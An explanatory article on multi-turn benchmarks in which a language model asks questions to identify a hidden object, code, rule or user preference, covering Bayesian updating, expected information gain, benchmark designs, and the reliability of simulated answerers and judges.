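# Multi-turn benchmarks in which a language model asks questions to narrow down a hypothesis or a user preference

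## What these benchmarks test, and the arithmetic behind them

A question-asking benchmark tests whether a language model, the questioner, can find something hidden by asking about it over several turns. The hidden target may be an object, a secret code, a rule, a diagnosis or a person's taste. The answerer, which may be a program, another language model or a person, replies to each question before the questioner asks the next. At the end, the questioner names what it thinks the target is. Researchers build these tests because people seldom put everything an assistant needs into their first message, and an assistant that answers anyway has to guess the rest.

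The simplest form is the parlour game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other has twenty yes/no questions to find it. In a small version, the object is one of eight animals: dog, cow, bat, dolphin, eagle, penguin, trout or frog. The questioner first asks whether the animal is a mammal. The answer is no, so four animals remain. The second question is whether the animal is a bird, and a yes leaves the eagle and the penguin. The third is whether it can fly. The answer is no, so the questioner names the penguin.

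Even this game takes several skills. The questioner has to form a list of candidates, which was easy here because the rules listed them but is much harder when the target could be any object. It has to choose a question whose answer will narrow the list. It has to update the list after each answer, and a player who asks about dolphins on the third turn has failed to use the first answer. It also has to guess at the right time, since a guess with two animals left is wrong half the time and another question with one left is wasted. A model can be good at one of these skills and bad at another, and you can't tell which from its win rate.

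### Problems with a piece missing

Most reasoning tests give the model every fact it needs to solve the problem, as when it must combine the numbers 3, 8, 4 and 6 to make 24. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this passive reasoning and contrasts it with active reasoning, in which the model starts with part of the information and has to get the rest from someone. The paper's examples are a travel agent, who cannot plan a trip without asking about budget and free time, and a doctor, who cannot diagnose without asking about symptoms.

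Models that can solve a problem once they have all the facts often fail to identify which missing facts to ask for. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with logic problems that had some of their facts removed. The models answered correctly when they were given the missing values. When they had to pick the smallest set of facts that would settle the problem, none of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, chose the right set in more than 40% of the problems that lacked two facts, or in more than 20% of those that lacked three. This measure is strict, because a set with one wrong fact counts as a miss.

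The target can also be a user's unstated preference, as in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025). For example, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurant tips in Mumbai without mentioning this. The questioner succeeds if it discovers the preference and recommends accordingly. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) includes a film task in which the questioner has ten turns to work out a simulated viewer's taste before it picks a film. The possible tastes take the place of the eight animals, and there are more of them because preferences combine. If a user has three preferences, and each could take any of eight values, the questioner faces 512 combinations.

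### Candidates and beliefs

A candidate is one possible value of the hidden target. A belief assigns each candidate a probability, given the answers so far, and the probabilities sum to one. At the start of the animal game, each candidate has probability 1/8. After the first answer, the four mammals each have probability 0 and the other four animals each have probability 1/4.

The rule behind that step is Bayes' rule. In words: multiply each candidate's old probability by the chance that this candidate would have produced the answer just received, then divide by the total so that the results again sum to one. With *c* for a candidate and *a* for the answer:

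p(c | a) = P(a | c) × p(c) / Σ P(a | c′) × p(c′)

The sum in the denominator is over all candidates c′. The updated belief from each turn becomes the old probability in the next.

With a truthful answerer and clear questions, P(a | c) is always 1 or 0, and the rule amounts to crossing out names. The rule matters more when answers can be wrong. If the answerer is wrong 3% of the time, then after "no" to the mammal question, each of the four non-mammals has probability 0.97/4, or about 0.243, and each mammal has about 0.008. A later answer can still raise a mammal's probability. But if a questioner misunderstands an answer and sets the true target's probability to exactly 0, applying the rule correctly afterwards won't fix the mistake, because every later multiplication leaves that probability at 0.

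Researchers have to extract a language model's belief because the model does not print one as it plays. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal let the model keep its own list of animals and had it rate how compatible each one was with the answers so far. These ratings form a score vector, with one number per animal. Scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 2, and dividing each by 2 gives a belief of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Before the first question every animal fits perfectly, so the method starts from equal probabilities. It also drops and adds animals each round, a departure from strict Bayesian updating that Filbry and colleagues accept because nobody can list every animal in advance.

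Scaling the model's scores guarantees only that they sum to one. The result agrees with Bayes' rule if each score is proportional to the hypothesis's previous probability times the chance of the answer under that hypothesis. A model's scores may or may not meet this condition.

### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a belief contains, in bits:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

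For N equally likely candidates this reduces to log₂ N, the number of halvings needed to cut the list to one name. Eight equally likely animals give 3 bits, four give 2, and a belief that puts all the probability on one animal gives 0. Unequal probabilities lower the figure, so the belief of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 gives about 1.78 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely candidates.

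A good question is one that will lower entropy, but the questioner has to choose it before it knows the answer. It can therefore only work out an average. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now, minus the entropy that each possible answer would leave, weighted by how likely that answer is:

EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ P(a) × H(after a)

Here are four possible opening questions in the animal game, with a truthful answerer.

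| Question | Animals for yes / no | Bits left after yes | Bits left after no | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | 4 / 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Can it fly? | 2 / 6 | 1 | 2.58 | 0.81 |
| Is it a penguin? | 1 / 7 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.54 |
| Is it a living thing? | 8 / 0 | 3 | cannot occur | 0 |

In the penguin row, the answer is yes with probability 1/8, which ends the game and gains all 3 bits. With probability 7/8 the answer is no, which gains only 0.19 bits because seven animals remain. The expected gain is therefore 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits. Expected gain is a fairer measure of a question than the gain in a single game, because a player can ask a poor question and still name the right animal by luck.

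The prompts in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) separate questions about a property, such as the mammal question, from questions that name one candidate. Naming a candidate yields more information as the list shrinks. It is worth 0.08 bits with a hundred candidates left, 0.54 with eight, 0.81 with four, and a full bit with two, when it splits the list as evenly as any question can. The value of the flying question also depends on when it is asked, rising from 0.81 bits as an opening question to a full bit once only the eagle and the penguin remain.

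### Why twenty questions do not find one thing in a million

A yes/no answer gives at most 1 bit of information on average, so twenty perfect questions give 20 bits. That is enough to distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely candidates, because there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of twenty yes/no answers and each can identify one candidate. If the rules reserve the twentieth turn for the final guess, only nineteen questions can narrow the candidates, and the maximum halves to 2¹⁹ = 524,288.

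Real games fall well short of this, first because even splits are hard to find. A perfect question needs a property that half of the remaining candidates share and that the questioner can put into words. "Is it alive?" may work on the first turn. After ten good answers, the remaining candidates resemble one another, and few plain questions split them evenly. Huang and colleagues saw the fall in entropy often level off late in their games.

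Answers are also less clean than the arithmetic assumes. Chopsticks may or may not contain metal, so the honest reply to a question about metal is "maybe". *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) reports that in an early version of its game, around 20% of the replies about everyday things were "Maybe", and volunteers who checked 300 replies judged about 3% of them wrong. If a yes/no answerer errs at random 3% of the time, a question that splits the candidates evenly yields about 0.81 bits instead of 1. Twenty such questions yield about 16 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 70,000 candidates instead of the million or so possible with error-free answers.

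A third obstacle is that the questioner usually has no list of the possible answers. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) gave models up to 30 turns to identify a hidden city from the world's 40 most populous, which is 5.32 bits of uncertainty. Perfect play would take about six turns on average, including the turn that names the city. In their January 2026 results, small open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families averaged between 7 and 16 turns when they could see the remaining cities, and between 15 and 30 when they could not. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which did best with the list, averaged 7.1 turns with it and 14.9 without it.

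Bad questions don't account for all of that doubling. A questioner without the list does not know that only 40 cities are possible, and if it treats 10,000 cities as equally likely, it faces 13.3 bits of uncertainty. The comparison does show that this model could split a visible list almost optimally, and that most of its extra turns came from having to supply the candidates itself.

### Where the benchmarks came from

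Two projects from 2023 set the pattern for these benchmarks, though their scores are now out of date. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) is a testbed for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, over whole conversations. Two of its eight tasks were guessing games. In one, the questioner had twenty yes/no questions to identify one of 158 objects. In the other, Guess My City, the questioner had to identify one of 100 large cities and could also ask open questions, such as one about a favourite local dish, whose answers can carry more than one bit. The questioner lost a point for every question that failed to name the target. The project's lasting contribution was to use a language model as the answerer, which made it practical to play thousands of games. The team generated 100,000 games for each task, in which the questioner won 31% of the object games and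 53% of the city games. GPT-4 scored 95.7 on the object game and 92.3 on the city game, where 50 is the average of those recorded games and 100 is the maximum. It beat every model the team had trained, but the team suspected that it had an advantage because GPT-3.5 had written the original data. They also stated that they were testing training algorithms, not skill at talking to people.

Zhang and colleagues used the game to test the questioner. The targets were 500 everyday things and 500 celebrities, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave the answers. As questioner, GPT-4 won 31% of the games about things and 50% of those about celebrities. On smaller sets of 30 targets each it won 49% and 59%, against 24% and 31% for human volunteers. Identifying one of 500 targets takes just under 9 bits, so twenty questions would be ample for a questioner who had the list, but the models never saw it. The researchers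 also had the model state its five best guesses before each question. They sorted the weaker models' failures into naming single objects too early, repeating questions and contradicting earlier answers. GPT-4 missed "yoga mat" in all five runs because it asked each time whether the object was plastic, and after a yes its top guesses included only typical plastic goods. Letting one model make the last guess in another's game showed that success depended on both the questions and the guess. On a score that rewards quick wins, GPT-4's games fell from 0.26 to 0.10 when the much weaker Vicuna 7B finished them, while Vicuna's games rose only from 0.07 to 0.08 when GPT-4 did.

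Later designs changed the replies, the answerer and the scoring. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the answerer can also reply "Invalid" or "Repeated", which identifies wasted turns in the record. *Query Your Way Out* (2026) replaces yes/no questions with multiple-choice ones, and the answerer checks the options against a reference text that the questioner never sees. Badola and colleagues generate the answers with fixed rules instead of a language model, which removes the answerer's own mistakes. Pedrozo and colleagues count the bits gained on every turn. Huang and colleagues record final sufficiency, which is whether the collected answers leave only one possible target, regardless of what the questioner then replies.

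A benchmark called "Twenty Questions" no longer necessarily tests how well a model asks questions. In the version by Badola and colleagues, the model under test picks the secret word and answers the questions, and it loses only if its answers contradict one another. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 95.5% in 2025, which measures its consistency but not its skill at asking questions.

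## How a round is built, and who gives the answers

In all of these benchmarks, the model asks questions, receives replies and gives a final answer. The details differ considerably, and a score means little to a reader who doesn't know them.

### One round, step by step

*TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a code-breaking game adapted from the board game Turing Machine. Its rules force the questioner to take one step at a time. The hidden target is a three-digit code, with one digit from 1 to 5 each for blue, yellow and purple, so there are 125 candidates. The questioner has four to six verifiers, each of which tests a code against one rule. It is shown the rules that each verifier might be using, but is not told which one is in force. The right code satisfies all the rules in force.

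Suppose one verifier compares yellow with purple. Its rule may be that yellow is smaller than, equal to, or larger than purple, and in this game it is "equal". The questioner opens the round by proposing a code, say blue 2, yellow 4, purple 3, which stays fixed until the round ends. It then picks up to three verifiers, one after another, and each returns "pass" or "fail". The yellow-purple verifier returns "fail". That rules out "larger", because a yellow 4 and a purple 3 would have passed. Eliminating the 50 codes in which yellow is larger leaves 75.

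The questioner can now submit a code, which ends the game whether the code is right or wrong, or skip and propose another. Here it skips, tries yellow 3 and purple 3 in the next round, and gets a "pass". The rule must be "equal", which leaves 25 codes to narrow down using the other verifiers.

The questioner must write every move in a fixed format. If a move is malformed or illegal, the program logs the error and prompts the questioner to try again, so a formatting mistake does not lose the game. In the word-chaining task of Multi-Turn Puzzles (Badola and colleagues), however, a model loses immediately if it picks a word outside the allowed list, so a low score may reflect careless reading as much as weak reasoning.

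TurnBench also has a harder mode, Nightmare, in which the questioner picks one verifier but a different one replies, so the questioner has to work out the hidden pairing as well as the rules. In the 2025 results, this change cut the share of games won by o4-mini-high from 81.5% in the normal mode to 11.1%, and by Gemini-2.5-Flash from 78.5% to 17.8%. Five people new to the game averaged 96% in the normal mode and 94% in Nightmare. The Nightmare figures come from only 45 games, but the models' drops are too large to be noise.

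A free-form game has the same steps with fewer constraints. In the Twenty Questions part of MT-InfoSeek, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, the questioner is told only that the target, X, is a thing and that there are 20 turns. On each turn it writes one yes/no question or one guess. The answerer is another language model, which has the object's name in its instructions. It may reply "yes", "no", "partially" or "not applicable", without explanation, and it announces a correct guess. The game ends after a correct guess or on the twentieth turn, when the questioner must guess. An earlier wrong guess uses one turn, just as a question does.

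### What the questioner is told

The opening instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In a 2025 study, Tsaknakis and colleagues ran their own version of Twenty Questions with and without telling the questioner the topic. GPT-4o-mini found 93% of the landmarks when it was told the topic and 13% when it wasn't. Claude-3.5-Haiku went from 90% to 7% on fruit. Animals were the exception. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well either way (93% and 97%), because most models open by asking whether the thing is alive. The study tested only small models on 20 objects per topic, but the drops on landmarks and fruit were far larger than any difference between the models when they were told the topic.

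In the other parts of MT-InfoSeek, the questioner chooses from a list of facts it may ask about. The logic task, for example, supplies rules about a person called Alice, some facts about her, and a statement to prove or disprove. The questioner asks about one attribute per turn. Choosing from a list is easier than inventing a question, so Huang and colleagues made the lists harder to use. In the clinical task, they added questions from unrelated guidelines. When one finding was missing, GPT-5 reached the right recommendation in 79.3% of cases with no irrelevant questions in the list and in 74.5% with ten.

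The logic prompt also includes a warning in capitals that the initial facts are insufficient and that the questioner must ask before answering. An assistant talking to a real user gets no such warning, so a good score on this task is weak evidence that a model would notice on its own that it should ask.

Instructions can also contain mistakes. In the circuit task of Multi-Turn Puzzles, the questioner feeds inputs to several small logic circuits and must work out the full table of inputs and outputs. The table has 24 entries and the questioner gets 18 queries, so it must deduce at least six entries from a list of the circuits' gates. The published prompt calls for two queries per turn in one place and only one in two others. Badola and colleagues count poor instruction following among the main sources of error in their benchmark, but contradictory instructions make instruction following harder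 to judge.

### What comes back

A yes/no reply carries at most one bit. Replies in a number game from AR-Bench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, can carry more. The model must find a four-digit number with no repeated digit, so there are 5,040 candidates, or 12.3 bits. Each question is a guess at the number, and the reply states how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place.

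Suppose the number is 4271 and the questioner guesses 1234. The 2 is in place, and the 1 and the 4 are present but misplaced, so the reply is "one and two". Of the 5,040 candidates, 216 would have produced that reply, so the guess gains about 4.5 bits. That is lucky, but even the average first guess gains about 2.8 bits, nearly three times the most a yes/no question can gain. However, the questioner has to combine two counts without knowing which digits they refer to.

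The replies in Twenty Questions are simpler, but a yes or no doesn't always fit. For example, whether the object is made of metal has no clear answer if the object is chopsticks. Huang and colleagues therefore also allow "partially" and "not applicable", which their analysis treats as a single third answer, "pass". A pass still helps narrow the search because it makes candidates with a clear yes or no answer less likely and leaves the borderline ones.

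The least constrained replies are in free prose. In AR-Bench's detective cases, the questioner interrogates five suspects, one of whom is the murderer, and each answers with a sentence or two of narrative. Only the murderer had all three of motive, opportunity and access to the weapon. Some suspects are meant to disrupt the investigation. The formulas for information gain can't be applied directly, because nobody can write down P(a | c), the chance of a given reply if a given suspect is guilty, for an answer like "I may have accidentally knocked against the candlestick". Zhou and colleagues instead prepared a list of key questions for each case and measured how many of them the conversation resolved.

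### Budgets and guesses

Some designs fix the number of questions. AR-Bench gives every game 25 rounds and takes the answer at the end. In the film task of Multi-Turn Puzzles, the questioner must ask exactly ten questions, even if it settles on an answer sooner. Because all models have the same opportunity to collect evidence, their questions are easier to compare, but the design can't show whether a model would stop at the right time.

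In TurnBench and most of MT-InfoSeek, the questioner decides when to stop asking. Huang and colleagues end the game after ten turns, usually without telling the questioner about the limit, and they found that this cap made little difference to whether models collected enough information. A very generous limit changes what a score measures. Badola and colleagues' Word Guess allows 40 attempts at a list of 40 words, so any model that never repeats a guess will find the word, and only the number of attempts separates good players from bad.

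Designers must also decide how many questions a model may ask per turn. In the logic and gene-regulation tasks of MT-InfoSeek, models often gathered more of the information they needed when they asked, say, four questions over four turns rather than all at once. This is expected, because a model that asks one question at a time can use each answer to choose the next question. In the maths task, however, limiting models to one question per turn often backfired, because they stopped early and guessed.

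The last choice is when to take the guess. Most benchmarks take it once, at the end. Tsaknakis and colleagues take one after every turn, outside the dialogue, so guessing doesn't use up a question. A language model judges each guess against the hidden target, and the game ends as soon as one passes. This shows at which turn the questioner first had enough information to guess correctly. But the questioner no longer has to decide when to stop, and it gets up to 20 chances to be right instead of one. The team also reports the average turn at which games ended, counting each failure as the maximum of 20 turns (10 in the preference tasks). A low average can therefore come from quick successes or from few failures.

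### The set-ups compared

The table leaves out word chaining, in which nothing is hidden.

| Benchmark and task | What is hidden | Who answers, and how | Budget | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Turn Puzzles: Word Guess | One of 40 five-letter words | Program; a colour for each letter | 40 guesses | Number of guesses needed |
| Multi-Turn Puzzles: films | A simulated viewer's taste | Program; yes, no or no preference | 10 questions, all used | Rank of the chosen film |
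| Multi-Turn Puzzles: circuits | The workings of several logic circuits | Program; one output bit | 18 queries | Share of circuits right |
| Multi-Turn Puzzles: Twenty Questions | A word that the tested model picks | The tested model; yes or no | Up to 20 questions | Share of games without a contradiction |
| AR-Bench: detective cases | The murderer among five suspects | Llama-3.1-405B; narrative | 25 rounds | Accuracy |
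| AR-Bench: situation puzzles | The story behind a strange event | Llama-3.1-405B; yes or no | 25 rounds | Textual overlap with the true story |
| AR-Bench: number guessing | A four-digit number | Program; two digit counts | 25 rounds | Exact match |
| MT-InfoSeek: logic, maths, genes | A truth value, a quantity, or a network's final state | Program; the value of one fact | Up to 10 turns | Final sufficiency and accuracy |
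| MT-InfoSeek: clinical | The right recommendation | GPT-5-mini; a finding or "not sure" | Up to 10 turns | Accuracy |
| MT-InfoSeek: Twenty Questions | An object, animal, place or food | GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-30B; yes, no or pass | 20 turns | Accuracy |
| Tsaknakis and colleagues: Twenty Questions | One of 20 objects in one of five topics | GPT-4o; yes, no or not applicable | 20 turns, a guess after each | Success rate |
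| Tsaknakis and colleagues: advice and summaries | One to three preferences | GPT-4o; free text | 10 turns, an attempt after each | Success rate, graded by GPT-4o |
| TurnBench | A three-digit code and the rules behind it | Program; pass or fail | Until the questioner submits | Correct code |

The percentages in the last column are not comparable. A random guess is right 20% of the time in the detective cases, 50% in the logic task, 0.8% in TurnBench and once in 5,040 tries in the number game. The overlap score for situation puzzles compares the questioner's story with the true one character by character, so a story that gets the events wrong can still score well if its wording is similar.

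A model can also do well without asking anything if the opening message already makes one answer likely. Huang and colleagues tested this on MediQ, an earlier benchmark of medical cases. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking picked the right option in 58% to 69% of cases from the opening information alone, and in 86% to 91% with the full information.

To prevent this in their own logic task, they run every problem twice from the same opening facts, once with the statement true and once with it false. A model that always gives the likelier-looking answer therefore gets exactly half right. They found this control in none of the seven other benchmarks they compared, which include AR-Bench and the *Interactive Benchmarks* of Yue and colleagues (2026).

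### When the model under test gives the answers

Multi-Turn Puzzles includes a reversed Twenty Questions, in which a program asks the questions and the model under test picks the secret word from a list of 80 to 100 nouns. The list gives each noun at least seven attributes from WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories. The model must answer from these attributes even when they conflict with common sense. If the list doesn't give "pet" as an attribute of "dog", a model that chose "dog" must say that its word is not a type of pet.

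The program checks the model's answers for contradictions without access to the secret word. It keeps a set of the words that fit every answer so far, and the model loses as soon as an answer leaves that set empty. Suppose the list is chihuahua, salmon, teapot and spoon, and the model says that its word is an animal. That leaves chihuahua and salmon. If the model then says that the word is a container, it loses because neither word fits. It also loses if it says that the word is not a physical entity, because every word on the list is one. If it instead says that the word is not a fish, only chihuahua is left. The program then asks whether that is the word, and the model loses if it says "no". The model also loses if it says "yes" to any word that its earlier answers had excluded.

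The program is designed to set traps of this kind. When it asks about an attribute, 10% of the time it picks one that only excluded words have, and another 10% of the time it picks one that all remaining words share. When it names a word, it picks an excluded one 15% of the time. A model that answered yes or no at random would contradict itself on about one attribute question in ten. The model wins if its answers are still consistent after the program's final guess.

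A contradiction shows that the model lost track of its answers, but a game without one does not show that the model chose a word at the start. A model that chose no word would still win every game if it kept its answers consistent with at least one word. In 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash-lite, the cheapest of the three Gemini 2.0 models in the comparison, scored 82.5%, so small models did not yet reliably keep their answers consistent.

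### Programs as answerers

A program that answers by fixed rules is always right if its code is right, and it gives every model the same answer to the same question. But its designers must know in advance what the questioner may ask. This method works for the number game, which has 5,040 possible guesses, but not for a situation puzzle, where the questioner may ask something the designers didn't foresee, such as whether the dead man had a twin.

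In MT-InfoSeek's structured tasks, the hidden target often leaves some of the other facts open, so the answering program can be more or less helpful while remaining truthful. Suppose Alice is kind exactly when she is generous or patient, and the hidden target is that she is kind. If the questioner asks whether she is generous, a cooperative program says yes, which establishes that she is kind. An adversarial program says no, which is also consistent with the target, and the questioner has to ask about patience as well. Huang and colleagues use the adversarial version in their main tests so that a model can't succeed through lucky replies.

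They also tested how much this choice matters by rerunning the gene-regulation task on four models with two other answerers, one cooperative and one that picks at random among the valid replies. All four models did best with the cooperative one. But as the number of missing facts rose from one to four, the share of games in which the models collected enough facts fell by 25 to 39 percentage points with the cooperative answerer and by 30 to 42 with the random one. Hostile replies alone therefore do not explain the task's difficulty.

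Simulated users can also differ in how much they volunteer. In work by Tsaknakis and colleagues, they normally answer only what the questioner asks. When the team let the users comment on draft summaries of patents, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 100%.

### Language models as answerers

Open-ended questions need an answerer that can understand them. In practice this is a language model, which sometimes makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens on AR-Bench's situation puzzles. They wrote correct answers by hand for 200 questions that GPT-4o had asked, and added TurtleBench, an existing set of human-checked puzzles. Llama-3.1-405B, the answerer in their experiments, answered correctly 96% of the time.

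At 96% accuracy, the questioner gets an average of one wrong answer per 25-round game, and if the errors are independent, only 36% of games are free of them. The check also covers only the yes/no puzzles. In the detective cases, the same model replies in free prose, where it is much harder to say what a correct reply would be. It also decides which key questions a conversation has resolved, so a misreading of the story could affect both the answers it gives and the grade.

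Huang and colleagues made the most thorough checks. They first asked each answerer in Twenty Questions the same question three times. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct gave the same reply all three times for about 95% of the questions, and GPT-5-mini for about 92%. They then had a person label 300 questions without seeing the models' replies. GPT-5-mini agreed with the person on 94% to 95% of them, and Qwen on 91% to 93%. Qwen was therefore more consistent but less accurate, so a benchmark that reports only self-consistency has not shown that its answerer is right.

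Most of the disagreements concern borderline cases. When asked whether Mount Rushmore is man-made, Qwen answered yes, while GPT-5-mini and the newer GPT-5.4 passed on the question. Some disagreements are harder to excuse. When asked whether a T-Rex is a living thing, Qwen and GPT-5-mini answered no, while GPT-5.4 and the human annotator answered yes.

The most favourable figure comes from an audit of 111 finished games. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the turns independently, and the team kept the 1,669 turns on which both gave the same definite yes or no. GPT-5-mini had given the same answer on 99.9% of those turns, and 110 of the games contained no error that this method could find. The questioner failed in 72% of the games, so wrong answers to clear questions can't be the main reason for the failures.

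However, the audit leaves out every turn on which the two stronger models disagreed or saw no clear answer. These could be as many as a quarter of the turns, and they are where an answerer is most likely to mislead. They also tend to come late in the game, when the questions get finer. The 99.9% figure is therefore good evidence about plain questions, but the 94% to 95% agreement with a person is a safer guide for a whole game.

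In the clinical task, the answerer has a list of findings about the patient and must decide whether the wording of a question matches one of them. If nothing matches, it replies "not sure". A manual audit of 200 replies found 7% clearly wrong and another 5% debatable. The typical error was too loose a match, such as answering a question about the type of hair loss with how long it had lasted. Replies to GPT-5 were clearly wrong 5% of the time, compared with 9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The weaker questioner therefore received slightly less reliable answers, which slightly exaggerates the performance gap between the two models.

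### Judges and simulated users

When the final answer is free text, it has to be graded, and grading mistakes affect the score. Tsaknakis and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether an answer respected all of a user's preferences. To audit the judge, they gave three Claude Sonnet models the complete conversations and the judge's verdicts, and took a majority vote on whether the judge had followed its instructions. GPT-4o had done so in 74% of conversations, GPT-4o-mini in 41% and Mistral-7B in 11%.

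The team takes the 74% as support for choosing GPT-4o, which was clearly the best of the three. But something still went wrong in about a quarter of the conversations. The rate per verdict must be better than 74%, because a conversation contains several verdicts. If each conversation had five, 74% would correspond to about 94% per verdict. The audit measured how often the judge departed from its instructions, not how many verdicts were wrong, and it covered only the advice task.

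A game stops at the first answer the judge accepts, so a wrong acceptance ends it as a success, while a wrong rejection usually adds one turn. If a judge accepted 5% of bad answers, independently each time, about 40% of the conversations that should fail over ten turns would count as successes.

The audit doesn't cover the simulated user, which is also GPT-4o, and the published conversations give some reason for concern. In the Mumbai restaurant case, the user's only assigned preference is to avoid spicy food. When GPT-4o-mini asked about favorite cuisines, the user named Indian, Italian and Chinese. When Qwen2.5-7B asked much the same question, the user answered authentic Indian food, and soon afterwards the local dishes of Maharashtra. The user made up these preferences, which weren't in its profile, to keep the conversation going, and Qwen asked about the invented interest for several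 turns before it reached the real preference. Tsaknakis and colleagues attribute the delay to Qwen's narrow questions, which is fair, but the simulated user had also given the two models different preferences.

In TurnBench, a program can check the final code, but a judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, grades the reasoning. It extracts what the questioner concluded about each verifier and compares that with the rule in force. In a manual check of 120 outputs, the extraction step missed 13.7% of the conclusions, but 99.7% of those it extracted were genuine, and the comparison was right 99.4% of the time. Grading against a known rule is evidently much easier than judging whether a restaurant recommendation suits someone.

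### What a wrong answer does to a game

In the example with eight animals, suppose the hidden target is the penguin and the answerer wrongly says that it is not a bird. A questioner that only crosses out candidates has then lost the penguin for good, even if every later answer is true. The next answer, that the animal lays eggs, leaves the trout and the frog. The questioner then learns that the animal lives in the sea and names the trout with full confidence.

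Huang and colleagues allow for this when they analyse finished games. They multiply a candidate's probability by 0.98 if it fits the reply, by 0.02 if it contradicts the reply, and by 0.5 if the question has no clear answer for that candidate. After the false "no", the trout is 49 times as likely as the penguin, but the penguin is still possible. A truthful "yes" to "Does it have feathers?" makes the two equally likely again. A second such answer, perhaps about wings, makes the penguin 49 times as likely as the trout, so it has taken three questions to reach the odds that one truthful reply would have given.

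The questioner can recover from a wrong answer this way only if it asks those questions. Once it has been told that the animal is not a bird, it may see a question about feathers as redundant, and a scorer that penalises redundant questions will penalise that one. Repeating the original question is easier but less useful. When asked the same question three times, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer each time for more than 90% of questions, so a similar answerer that gets a question about the T-Rex wrong will probably get it wrong again.

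## Compound, invalid and repeated questions

A benchmark that limits how many questions a model may ask needs a rule for what counts as one question. The natural unit is the atomic question, which asks about one thing, so its answer has one meaning. For example, "Does the person wear a hat?" is atomic, while "Does the person wear a hat and glasses?" is compound.

### What a compound question costs

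Suppose the hidden target is one of eight people. Two wear a hat and glasses, two wear only a hat, two wear only glasses, and two wear neither. Asking whether the person wears a hat leaves four people whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. Asking whether the person wears both gets a "yes" one time in four, which leaves two people and gains 2 bits. A "no" leaves six people and gains only 0.42 bits. The expected gain is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits. After a "no", the person could still be wearing only a hat, only glasses, or neither.

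A compound question sometimes yields more information than a simple one. Suppose that 12 of 16 people wear hats, 12 wear glasses and 9 wear both. Asking whether the person wears a hat yields 0.81 bits, while asking whether they wear both yields 0.99, because 9 is closer than 12 to half of 16.

The stronger reason to prefer atomic questions is that it's clear what the answer refers to. If a questioner asks "Does it live in Africa, and is it dangerous?", a "no" may deny either half or both. The answerer, the questioner and whoever scores the game may each read it differently. A questioner that takes it to mean "not in Africa" could permanently rule out the giraffe, even if it is the correct answer.

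Allowing more kinds of reply can even reward compound questions. In the Twenty Questions part of MT-InfoSeek, the answerer may say "partially". If it gave that answer whenever exactly one of two traits held, the compound question about the eight people would have three outcomes, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and would gain 1.5 bits, more than the 1-bit maximum for a yes/no question. Huang and colleagues tell the questioner to ask exactly one question per turn and to begin it with "Is X" where possible. This rules out asking two questions in a row, but "Is X red and round?" still fits the pattern.

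### When compound questions make a game too easy

Compound questions can make the game trivial when the questioner can see a closed list of all the candidates. For example, "Is it a bat, a cow, a dog or a dolphin?" splits the eight animals in the earlier example into two groups of four. A questioner can halve any list this way on every turn, so it could identify one of 500 objects after nine answers without knowing anything about them. Its score would measure only its ability to list half of the remaining candidates.

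Filbry and colleagues let their questioner ask any yes/no question, so they had to deal with compound questions. The target may be any existing animal, so the questioner has no list of candidates to split in half. In ProteinWorld, their second test, the questioner sees the full list of invented protein classes but can only choose from a fixed set of experiments, so it can't ask a question that names half the classes.

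A rule against compound questions would not be enough on its own. "Does its name begin with a letter from A to D?" is atomic, and by coincidence it picks out the same four animals as "Is it a mammal?" A measure based on the size of the split gives both questions 1 bit, although only the second requires any knowledge of animals.

### Keeping questions to one thing at a time

The strictest method lets the questioner only name a variable. In the logic task of MT-InfoSeek, the questioner must write "Is Alice" followed by one attribute, and in the gene-regulation task it gives the name of one gene. A program can look up the value, and the format prevents compound questions.

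A clear question can still be invalid under such rules. In 97% of the logic problems, more than one smallest set of facts would settle the answer. Huang and colleagues pick one of these sets and forbid questions about the alternatives, so that every model faces the same task. In one game, Alice is elegant if she is busy, elated and uptight. The questioner, gpt-oss-20B, was not allowed to ask whether she was elated, and the set it had to find contained "sincere" instead. The choice of set seems to matter little. When the team chose different sets for the problems with three missing facts, none of the changes in final sufficiency was clearly larger than the difference between two runs of the same set-up.

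Questions and answers in a fixed form can still be ambiguous. In the sample dialogues from Badola and colleagues' film task, nearly every question compares two films. The films often differ in more than one attribute, so the viewer's choice doesn't reveal which attribute decided it. In MT-InfoSeek's clinical task, the ambiguity can come from the listed facts, one of which is a broad psychiatric screen that combines several conditions. When a questioner asked specifically about mania, the answerer matched the question to the whole screen, and the human auditor judged the match borderline.

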